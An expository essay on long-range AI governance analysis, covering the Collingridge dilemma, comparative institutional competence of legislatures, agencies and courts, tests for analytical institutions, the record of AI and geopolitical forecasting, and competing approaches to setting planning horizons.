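# Which Institutions Can Do Long-Range Governance Analysis of Transformative AI

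## What long-range governance analysis is and what an institution needs to do it

Long-range governance analysis of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of what future advanced AI may do and which laws, rules and institutions could deal with it. Governments, foundations and companies commission it because many responses take years to prepare. A legislature has to debate a statute, a new agency has to hire staff, and a treaty needs partners. Analysts therefore have to reason about systems that nobody has built yet, and whoever pays for the work has to judge which institution can do this well.

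Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term describes an effect, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind, and a highly capable system that hardly anyone used would not qualify. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Among other things, analysts have to estimate whether and when frontier AI will become transformative.

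Governance includes more than what governments do. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an introduction to the part of the field concerned with very long-term effects, counts norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions as governance if they shape how the development and use of AI affects society. A company's internal rule about which models it will release is governance in this sense, and so is a court's ruling on who pays for an AI accident.

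### The parts of the work

Suppose a ministry asks who should pay when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, causes a loss that its maker did not foresee. The analyst begins by establishing facts: what such agents do now, who sells them, how often they fail, and what their developers have learned from internal tests. Forecasting comes next. A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event is, in a form that someone can later score, such as a 30% chance that agents will settle most small insurance claims by a given year. (How accurate such forecasts are depends heavily on how far ahead they reach.)

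A scenario is a possible future, worked out in detail, that planners use to test a plan without claiming that it will happen. A liability rule might work well in a future with five large developers and fail in one where thousands of people run copied models at home, so both futures are worth writing down even if neither is likely.

With those materials the analyst can compare policy options, here perhaps compulsory insurance, licensing, or strict liability, under which the maker pays whether or not it was careless. Each option needs legal authority, which an agency may already hold under an old statute or the legislature may have to grant. Drafting then turns the preferred option into text. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* warns that one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. The last task is to set signals, observable events such as the first large loss that no insurer will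 cover, which show that the assumptions behind the advice have failed and the question should be reopened.

In *Advanced AI Governance*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly divides the field's research into work on problems, options and prescriptions. Problem-clarifying research estimates what Maas calls strategic parameters: what AI systems will exist, how dangerous they will be, who will build them, and when intervention is likely to work. Facts, forecasts and scenarios belong here. Option-identifying research lists the actors who could shape AI, the levers each holds, and how others might influence them. Prescriptive research sets priorities and makes concrete proposals, some of which rely on existing legal powers and some of which need new ones. Drafting belongs in this third category, and signals fit best beside what Maas calls future-proofing.

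In his review of the literature, Maas found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals, so anyone commissioning analysis will find accounts of the danger more easily than usable legal text. He also estimated that his review caught at best about 70% of the research on many of the questions, partly because much important work is unpublished. A search of the public literature will therefore miss some of what specialists already know.

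The parts depend on one another. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes a sequence that runs from strategy research, which picks high-level goals, through tactics and policy development to advocacy and implementation. An early forecast can overturn a later plan. For example, if transformative AI is close, slowly training a large body of experts seems unlikely to be worthwhile. Later work also informs earlier work, as when people who talk to officials learn that a favoured proposal has no chance. Different institutions can handle different stages, but someone has to pass the results between them.

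### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the central problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes the best-known wording in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, companies have invested, users have formed new habits, and change has become slow and expensive. For example, regulators began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty vehicles were on the road.

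Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the record of the past half-century refutes the strict version of the dilemma. That version would make long-range analysis pointless, since early analysts would know too little and late ones could change too little. Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and looks at how each varied. Some new technologies caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant from combustion, so regulators could work out the danger even though the product was new. Knowledge was poorer but control was better in civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent operators and wide agreement that the danger was real allowed engineers to build in several layers of protection. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms, while experts assessed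 the risk. Parson admits that this last kind of case may show luck as much as good management.

His hard cases include AI, which he groups with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as weakly defined technologies. Each name covers many activities with different risks. Debate about such broad categories tends to polarise, and rules written for a whole category restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. The practical lesson for analysts is to study a particular route to harm, such as an agent that moves money without permission, rather than "the risk of AI" in general.

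Collingridge also proposed ways to handle the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, reduce the dogmatism of experts, and favour decisions that later evidence can correct. He also thought that knowledge about a class of similar decisions could prevent big mistakes before anyone understood the particular technology. This is the best justification for working years ahead, because an analyst who cannot say what AI will do in ten years may still be able to say which decisions would be hardest to reverse.

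Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options, usually for a legislature. Parson judges that it has rarely achieved its original aim of guiding collective decisions in advance, and that its practitioners drifted towards easier questions or turned it into a procedural formality. He attributes much of this failure to the fact that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and go to identifiable firms and buyers, while the harms tend to arrive late and spread thinly over many people. Those who expect to gain from a technology therefore have reason to fund studies and attend hearings from the start, while most of the people it will eventually harm do not yet know that they have a stake.

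### Choosing between flawed institutions

Lawyers use comparative institutional analysis to decide which body should handle a problem. Much of it goes back to *The Legal Process*, course materials that Harvard Law School professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks circulated in the 1950s. Their idea of institutional competence is that each organ of government is especially suited to certain decisions, so good government depends on giving decisions to the right organs as well as on finding the best policy. *The Making of The Legal Process* (Eskridge and Frickey, 1994) traces the idea to the judge Felix Frankfurter, who had taught Hart.

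Hart liked to teach it through an 1854 Massachusetts case about a railway's liability for goods it stored after a journey. Students traced how private custom, judges, legislators and regulators each shaped the liability rule, and saw what each could find out. Courts had poor means of learning social and economic facts, while legislatures could hold investigations and appoint commissions. Hart argued that agencies could combine a legislature's broad fact-finding with a court's attention to one problem at a time. Hart and Sacks also observed that often "the substance of decision cannot be planned in advance" although the procedure can. So a legislature that cannot yet write the right rule for transformative AI can still settle who will decide, on what evidence, and how fast.

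Hart and Sacks's scheme has a gap when applied to long-range analysis. *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (Kennedy 2022), a critique written in 1970 when Kennedy was a student, reconstructs its logic. Courts suit disputes about individual interests and past conduct, while legislatures suit disputes between groups about future conduct. Developing factual information and technical knowledge is only a subsidiary function that supports the other two, yet it makes up most of the work in long-range analysis. The scheme therefore helps to identify who should decide about AI, but gives less help in finding out who can know enough to advise. Kennedy also doubted that the theory could settle borderline cases. Under the theory, a judge must both seek the best result and stay within the judicial role, but might conclude after honest reflection that stepping outside the role would produce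 the better result.

The American legal scholar Neil Komesar argues in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1997) that the choice of institution matters as much as the choice of goal, and that markets, political processes and courts are all massive, complex and imperfect. Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, explains that every institution is imperfect because people participate in it unequally, which skews the results. Since no available body is flawless, a commissioner should compare their flaws.

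People break this rule easily. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, recounts how the economist Harold Demsetz condemned the "nirvana approach", which measures a real arrangement against an ideal one, two years after making the same mistake himself. Cole also retells Komesar's reply to Richard Epstein, a law professor who wanted courts to compensate many more landowners for the cost of regulation. Epstein worried about majorities exploiting a few owners, but Komesar answered that most such regulation comes from small groups that get their way at the expense of the many. Komesar added that courts could hear only a small fraction of the claims, and that a judiciary large enough to hear them all would be a different kind of institution. Likewise, in AI governance, evidence that an agency is slow does not show that some other body would be faster.

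### Scherer's comparison of legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer, an American attorney, applied this method to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), and could find no earlier scholarship that had done so. He compared how well national legislatures, administrative agencies and the tort system, in which people sue for compensation after an injury, could manage risks to the public from AI.

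| | Legislatures | Agencies | Tort courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic legitimacy | Strongest: voters choose the members and can contact them | Weaker: officials do not face election | Weaker: judges must follow the law even when the public dislikes it |
| Expertise | Weak: generalists rely on hearings and lobbyists | Strongest: specialists work on one field | Weak: judges and juries hear experts whom the parties pick |
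| Flexibility | High: members can delegate a task and later take it back | High at the founding, much lower once the statute fixes the agency's form | Low: rules evolve case by case, slowly and unevenly |
| Independence | Low: elections, fundraising and interest groups press on members | Higher: the law can protect leaders from dismissal, and staff can run their own investigations | Mixed: judges owe obedience to law, but the parties control the evidence |
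| Action before harm | Possible | Possible, through rules, standards and published warnings | Very limited: claims usually follow an injury |

Scherer concluded from this that legislatures should set the goals, because deciding how much public risk to accept is a question of values. He thought agencies should write the substantive rules and courts should allocate responsibility after an accident. He proposed a statute under which an agency would certify AI systems as safe. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while makers and sellers of an uncertified one would pay for harm regardless of fault.

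Scherer qualified nearly every cell of the comparison, and two of his caveats matter a great deal for long-range work. The first is that when a technology is young, the researchers building it may be the only people who can assess its risks, and private firms can outbid a regulator for them. The second is that expertise goes out of date. The dominant methods in AI had already changed repeatedly by 2016, so Scherer warned that experts in current AI might struggle to judge later systems. The large language models that now define the frontier emerged after his article, which supports his warning.

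Legislatures and agencies also have more freedom than courts to act before harm occurs, but Scherer wrote that "one may reasonably question how often they exercise that freedom in practice." Even an American federal agency that wants to act must first prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comment. By then the product may have already caused the harm or gone out of use.

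Courts are poor at foresight, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal design documents that few outsiders ever see. This evidence concerns the feature that caused one injury, however, and Scherer thought a single case could give a misleading picture of the whole technology. He added that wealth buys influence in all three settings, and he declined to say which suffers most. He was more hopeful about finding the responsible parties, because he expected large, highly visible companies to make the most significant advances in AI, which in Parson's terms is a favourable condition for control.

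Scherer's comparison does not consider universities, think tanks or AI companies as possible analysts, because he was asking who should regulate, and only public bodies can bind people by law. Analysis requires knowledge, time and access to evidence rather than legal power, and a private or academic body might do better than a government one on each of these. Scherer's point about expertise supports this, since it places the best early knowledge inside the firms that develop the technology. His criteria therefore need some adjustment before they can be used to compare analysts.

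### Six tests for an institution

Shaffer (2013) argues that comparative institutional analysis is empty unless it examines how real institutions operate in particular settings. A test of an institution should therefore look for something the institution has done or that its rules plainly permit. The procedure in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is a useful model. Rost asked the same six questions about six AI governance arrangements, rated each answer from strong to failing, and set out the evidence so that critics could dispute specific claims rather than a general impression. Rost was the only rater and accepts that another analyst could differ on borderline cases. The questions concern legitimate authority over AI, so they cannot measure the capacity to analyse it. Six other tests follow from the demands of long-range governance analysis and from Scherer's comparison.

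An institution needs a *mandate to look ahead*. Early work is valuable because of Collingridge's dilemma, but a mandate on paper proves little, given Scherer's doubt about unused powers. An institution passes if it has published a study of a harm that had not yet happened, and fails if its rules let it begin only after a claim or accident report.

Knowledge of AI dates quickly, so an institution's expertise should be judged by its staff's recent practice. Scherer asked whether even long experience with computer vision would qualify someone to assess a system that processes language. An institution passes this test if its technical staff have built or tested current frontier models and work alongside lawyers and economists. It fails if they last did such technical work on an earlier generation of systems, however distinguished they are.

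An institution needs access to non-public facts because developers hold test results and incident records that they never publish. It passes this test if it has a legal power or a signed agreement to obtain such material and can point to a finding that depended on it. It fails if every fact its reports give about a company's systems comes from that company's public announcements.

*Independence.* Komesar's idea of unequal participation and Parson's account of who gains early both point to the risk of capture, in which a public or research body comes to serve the interests it should be examining. The clearest evidence of independence is a published conclusion that damaged the institution's funder or the politicians it answers to. An institution fails this test if its contract lets the funder edit or withhold findings. Independence often conflicts with expertise and access, because the people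 with the most current knowledge tend to work for the companies under study.

Long-range governance analysis needs continuity over years. Scherer quotes James Landis, an early defender of administrative agencies, who thought that expertise came from studying a problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year". Somebody also has to watch the signals and correct the advice. An institution passes if it has returned to one of its old studies, scored the forecasts and published what it got wrong. It fails if the team disbands once it delivers the study and nobody maintains the list of signals.

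*Route to a decision.* An analyst does not need an electoral mandate, but whoever decides how much risk is acceptable needs legitimate authority, and the analysis has to reach them in time. Some institutions, which scholars call boundary organisations, exist to connect researchers with officials. Independence can make this test harder to pass, since Scherer notes that agencies protected from politics also grow distant from elected representatives. An institution passes only if a named minister, committee or board has a duty to answer its recommendations by a fixed date, so a report addressed to "policymakers" in general is not enough.

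## How far ahead useful analysis can reach

Researchers have scored many short-range forecasts but very few that reach decades ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions that ran from hours to years on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Older long-range predictions are much harder to check. Many are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the historical record, notes that a government may stop collecting the statistic a forecast depended on.

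### Forecasts made decades ahead

The main systematic evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and educated non-specialists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The groups were small. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including four proliferation experts, and the 1997 group had 34, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on borders.

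The team mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the experts' average error was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. The experts also beat a formula that predicted the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where experts' average error was 0.097 and non-experts' was 0.092, and error grew two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened. One plausible reason is that a bomb programme takes years of preparation that specialists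 know how to interpret, while a border can move after one war or political collapse.

Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The period was also fairly calm. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the risk of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the non-experts put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no war came, and would have scored worse if one had. A good record in quiet times is therefore weak evidence of who would have foreseen a rare catastrophe, and many questions about transformative AI concern such events.

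### Forecasts about AI

AI has changed much faster than borders or nuclear arsenals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

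In that tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a commissioner choosing advisers cannot use short-run scores to decide which side of the long-run argument to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extrapolation either.

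The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered that round of questions in August and September 2025. The panel returned to AI progress in spring 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its forecast for a test by METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human expert. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports another forecast about mathematics, made that summer by leading human and AI forecasters.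 Events quickly overtook both mathematics forecasts, and a model came close to the METR figure before the survey had closed.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | In 2022, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6% to the actual result | AI systems reached it in July 2025 |
| Will AI solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040? | 60%, from the median expert in 2025 | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 |
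| Will AI solve one during 2026? | 5%, in summer 2026 | The same proof settled it within months |
| How long a software task will AI complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours, from the median expert in April and May 2026 | A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8 |

The September proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it within 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

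The experts who said 60% by 2040 correctly thought the event more likely than not, but misjudged how soon it would happen. One surprise cannot refute a 5% forecast, since such events should happen one time in twenty, but several surprises in the same direction suggest a shared error. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, had a median answer of December 2035, but it required an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. That date can't be compared directly with the LEAP forecast, which was about a different event.

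In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers could have done well by expecting what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. The project's own scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

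For longer horizons there are only opinions, and they vary widely. In the spring 2026 survey, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all paid non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median date alone shows neither the disagreement between experts nor each expert's own uncertainty, which Murphy and colleagues say each account for about half the variation in LEAP forecasts.

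### AI systems as forecasters

A commissioner could now ask an AI system for forecasts instead of assembling a panel. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question on the platform's scale, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the next round. A larger team of all 274 programs did worse, losing by about 12 points.

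The spring questions opened from January and settled by May 2026, so none ran longer than about five months. A typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer questions covered May to August. These results show that AI systems can gather news, find base rates and weigh near-term evidence about as well as skilled people. They don't measure how well either group would forecast ten years ahead, where there is less to look up and more time for events to change the outcome.

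Another comparison has similar limits. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Some questions came from prediction markets, and forecasters could see the market price. In a pseudonymous critique, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 entrants reliably beat the price they had been given. Matching a good market is still useful, but most questions about AI law have no prediction market.

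Governance analysis also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder to make. A ministry, for example, wants to know what will happen if it requires licences, compared with what would happen otherwise. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Establishing cause is harder still, because if countries with licensing have more accidents, the accidents may have led them to adopt licensing. Nobody can rerun a country's history, so the institute's researchers are testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch the result. Until such tests provide more evidence, an AI forecast about the effect of a law deserves less trust than the same system's forecast of next quarter's sales.

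### Conclusions that rest on several steps

Suppose an adviser recommends that a country set up a public fund by 2036 to cover losses caused by AI agents. The case for the fund depends on four conditions: businesses let agents move money without approval, the losses fall largely on strangers, private insurers refuse to cover them, and courts decline to make developers pay. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The case would therefore fail about three times in four, even though each step sounds convincing.

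This arithmetic can also make a sound argument look weak. The steps may share a cause, so the later ones become more likely once the first comes true. If the first step has a 70% chance and each of the three later steps has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all four come true is 51%. The number of steps is also partly a matter of style. An adviser who divides the same argument into eight steps and gives each 70% out of modesty ends up below 6%.

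More than one chain of events may also lead to the same conclusion. If three independent chains would each justify the fund, and each has a 24% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 56%. Some measures are also worth taking for an unlikely event. A 24% chance of large uninsured losses may justify drafting a statute, which costs little, but not collecting premiums from every business that uses an agent.

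Recurring risks accumulate over time. If *f* is the chance of an event in one period and *T* is the number of periods, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, provided the periods are independent and *f* stays the same. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. Their forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened. Over a longer horizon, some accident of a general kind becomes more likely, even as any one detailed story about it becomes less credible. An analyst looking ten years ahead can say more about which kinds of loss a country should be able to handle than about how the first loss will happen.

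### Leaving some problems to later AI

Preparation takes years, but AI forecasts have gone out of date in months. One response is to ask which problems need human attention now, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Societies would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the AI, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital beings.

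Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, think that only one problem matters beforehand: making it safe. The AI would then help with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general rule and look for problems that cannot wait. Their tests come down to three questions:

- Does the problem arise before trustworthy superintelligent help is available? A new biological weapon might.
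- Does the opportunity to deal with it close early? States may find it easier to agree on sharing resources in space while none of them knows who will get there first.
- Can action now change when people get such help, or how they use it? A government that has no secure way to consult advanced AI may make its most important decisions without it.

If the answer to all three is no, the problem can probably wait, as with detailed safety standards for materials that nobody has invented. The method is useful because it depends more on the order of events than on their dates, and an analyst may know that a weapon will be feasible before a defence without knowing the year of either. It fails if the AI that is later meant to help turns out to be untrustworthy or belongs to a single company or state, so deferring a problem also means taking a risk on who will control that AI.

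### Building capacity before writing rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate without yet deciding what the rules will be. They reject leaving AI to the market, because competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety and the gravest risks fall on people outside those companies. They also reject strict precaution, which could drive development abroad and gives little guidance on what to restrict. Their argument rests on five assumptions.

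They assume first that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years. Experts in the spring 2026 LEAP survey gave a combined 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans in its impact, and a considerably smaller chance would be enough for the argument.

The second assumption is that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially under sensible governance. This is the most debatable of the five, and it is why they want to avoid heavy rules now. A reader who thinks catastrophe is likely would accept more delay and expense, but would still want a government able to act.

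The third is that nobody knows how or when transformative AI will arrive or how best to govern it, and the forecasting record strongly supports this. The fourth is that AI with both civilian and military uses will eventually need some governance. Few people dispute this in principle, but it does little to settle how much is needed.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have none ready. If an agency could hire experts and obtain legal powers in a few months, waiting would do little harm.

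Their proposals include powers to collect information from developers, whistleblower protections, channels for sharing information with allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, government testing of models before release, and security standards to prevent theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. An earlier essay on the same theme, *AI & Policy 1/3*, cites Britain's Climate Change Act as a precedent, which set carbon targets without fixing how to meet them.

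Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. That is more plausible for whistleblower protection than for mandatory testing, which could delay a product. They also write that "virtually anything" governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worth the cost, a standard that would justify almost any new office. *AI & Policy 1/3* lists other dangers, including that governments may design the wrong institutions and that a more capable state may serve its own interests at everyone else's expense. Someone must also decide when to use a power held in reserve, so capacity is worth little without agreed signals for when to act.

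### Resilience and "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring sudden transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish advances in what models can do from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. They expect the largest effects to take decades. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. They argue that harm and benefit come mostly from deployment, which gives people many chances to intervene.

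They consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks and recovering from them, whatever their source. Examples are incident reporting, stronger software defences and more technical expertise in government. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

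The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle this argument, since a model can prove a theorem long before hospitals or courts reorganise around it. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, challenges a weaker point in the argument by saying that AI companies could use their own systems to speed up AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them. There is now some evidence of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that continues, capabilities could advance faster than the institutions on which resilience depends. It would still not show that factories, schools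 and ministries will change as quickly.

The two camps later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what the industry is doing. Winter and Bullock want the same capacity, so a commissioner can help build it without first deciding who is right about speed.

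### Setting the horizon

Under Forethought's approach, how far ahead to look depends on the decision. The commissioner asks when each opportunity closes and how long the response takes, then works backwards to when work must start. An agreement on space resources may need a draft next year even if it concerns events decades away. A nearer problem may need no study if later AI could handle it.

Winter and Bullock's approach suggests looking about ten years ahead and focusing mostly on lead times. LEAP experts saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. If a legislature needs two years to pass a statute and an agency then needs three more to recruit staff and build a testing laboratory, the work would have to start by 2034 to be finished by 2039. Forecasters have so often predicted dates that were too late that a prudent ministry would start well before 2034.

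Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that analysts can usefully plan specific rules only a short time ahead, perhaps a year or two, because evidence from real use should shape those rules. Analysts can plan for resilience decades ahead, since better incident reporting or stronger software would help even if no one can predict which shock will come.

A commissioner who is unsure which of these views is right can set different horizons within one contract. Numerical forecasts of AI capabilities should reach one or two years ahead and include a simple trend line for comparison. The analysts should score and replace these forecasts every six months. Scenarios can run to 10 or 15 years, as long as nobody assigns a precise probability to a whole scenario. Beyond that, the commissioner should ask only which present decisions would be hard to undo.

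## Courts and law reform bodies

Scherer found that courts can rarely act before an injury, but courts still matter to long-range analysis. Lawsuits force companies and governments to hand over documents, rulings expose gaps in the law, and judges can strike down a plan that an agency spent years preparing. A few legal bodies close to the courts, such as law reform commissions, do have the job of looking ahead.

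### Why courts look backwards

A judge who is worried about AI cannot open an inquiry and can only rule on the issue if somebody sues. The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has refused to give general legal advice since 1793, when the justices declined to answer 29 questions from Thomas Jefferson about American neutrality in a European war.

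Claimants in US federal courts must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court rejected the case 5–4, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". It listed five events that would all have to occur before the government intercepted their calls. Many arguments about transformative AI depend on as many steps. A federal judge would usually have to dismiss a claim based on such an argument, although an analyst could still give useful advice by estimating how likely each step is.

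Once a case begins, the parties choose the questions the court considers. A group of programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their source code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about AI inputs. The question may matter to the whole industry, but the court left it unanswered because of how the programmers' lawyers had pleaded the case. The parties also pick most of the expert witnesses, and an appeals court normally works from the evidence that the trial court collected. A ruling on appeal can therefore rest on testimony about models that their makers have since withdrawn.

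Remedies are also limited to the case. A judge can award money, or order the defendant to do something or stop doing it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told federal judges that their orders should go no further than giving complete relief to the people who sued. Courts also split up disputes that an analyst would want to study together. According to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*, a California judge told a group of writers to bring their copyright claims against six AI companies in separate lawsuits.

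Judges make law for the future because later courts follow their rulings. But the order in which judges take up legal questions depends on who was hurt, who could afford a lawyer and who refused to settle.

### Rulings made in advance

Some courts can give advisory opinions, which answer a legal question before a dispute arises. Canada's government can refer questions to its Supreme Court, which advised in 1998 on whether Quebec could lawfully declare independence on its own. The EU's Court of Justice can review a treaty before the EU concludes it. In 2017 it blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data. Without waiting for the automated screening to injure anyone, it required a person to re-examine any match before officials acted against a passenger.

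A government could ask such a court whether a proposed AI licensing scheme would be constitutional, but asking it whether dangerous AI agents will exist by 2032 would not be useful. The answer may also take years. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change in March 2023, and the court replied in July 2025.

The German Federal Constitutional Court went further in its climate decision of 24 March 2021. Young people were among those who challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but set no path for later years. The court relied on Article 20a of the constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. Lawmakers had tied that duty to the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement, which implies a fixed amount of carbon dioxide that a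 country may still emit. The government's environmental advisers had put Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The 2019 law let the country use nearly all of that by 2030, after which the state would have to restrict travel, heating and much else abruptly. The court concluded that the law already endangered people's future freedom, and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to plan beyond 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

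This reasoning would be hard to apply to AI. AI has no agreed equivalent of the carbon budget, so a court could not calculate how much today's AI development limits future choices. Article 20a covers nature and animals but not technology in general. The court also had decades of climate science to draw on, whereas AI experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

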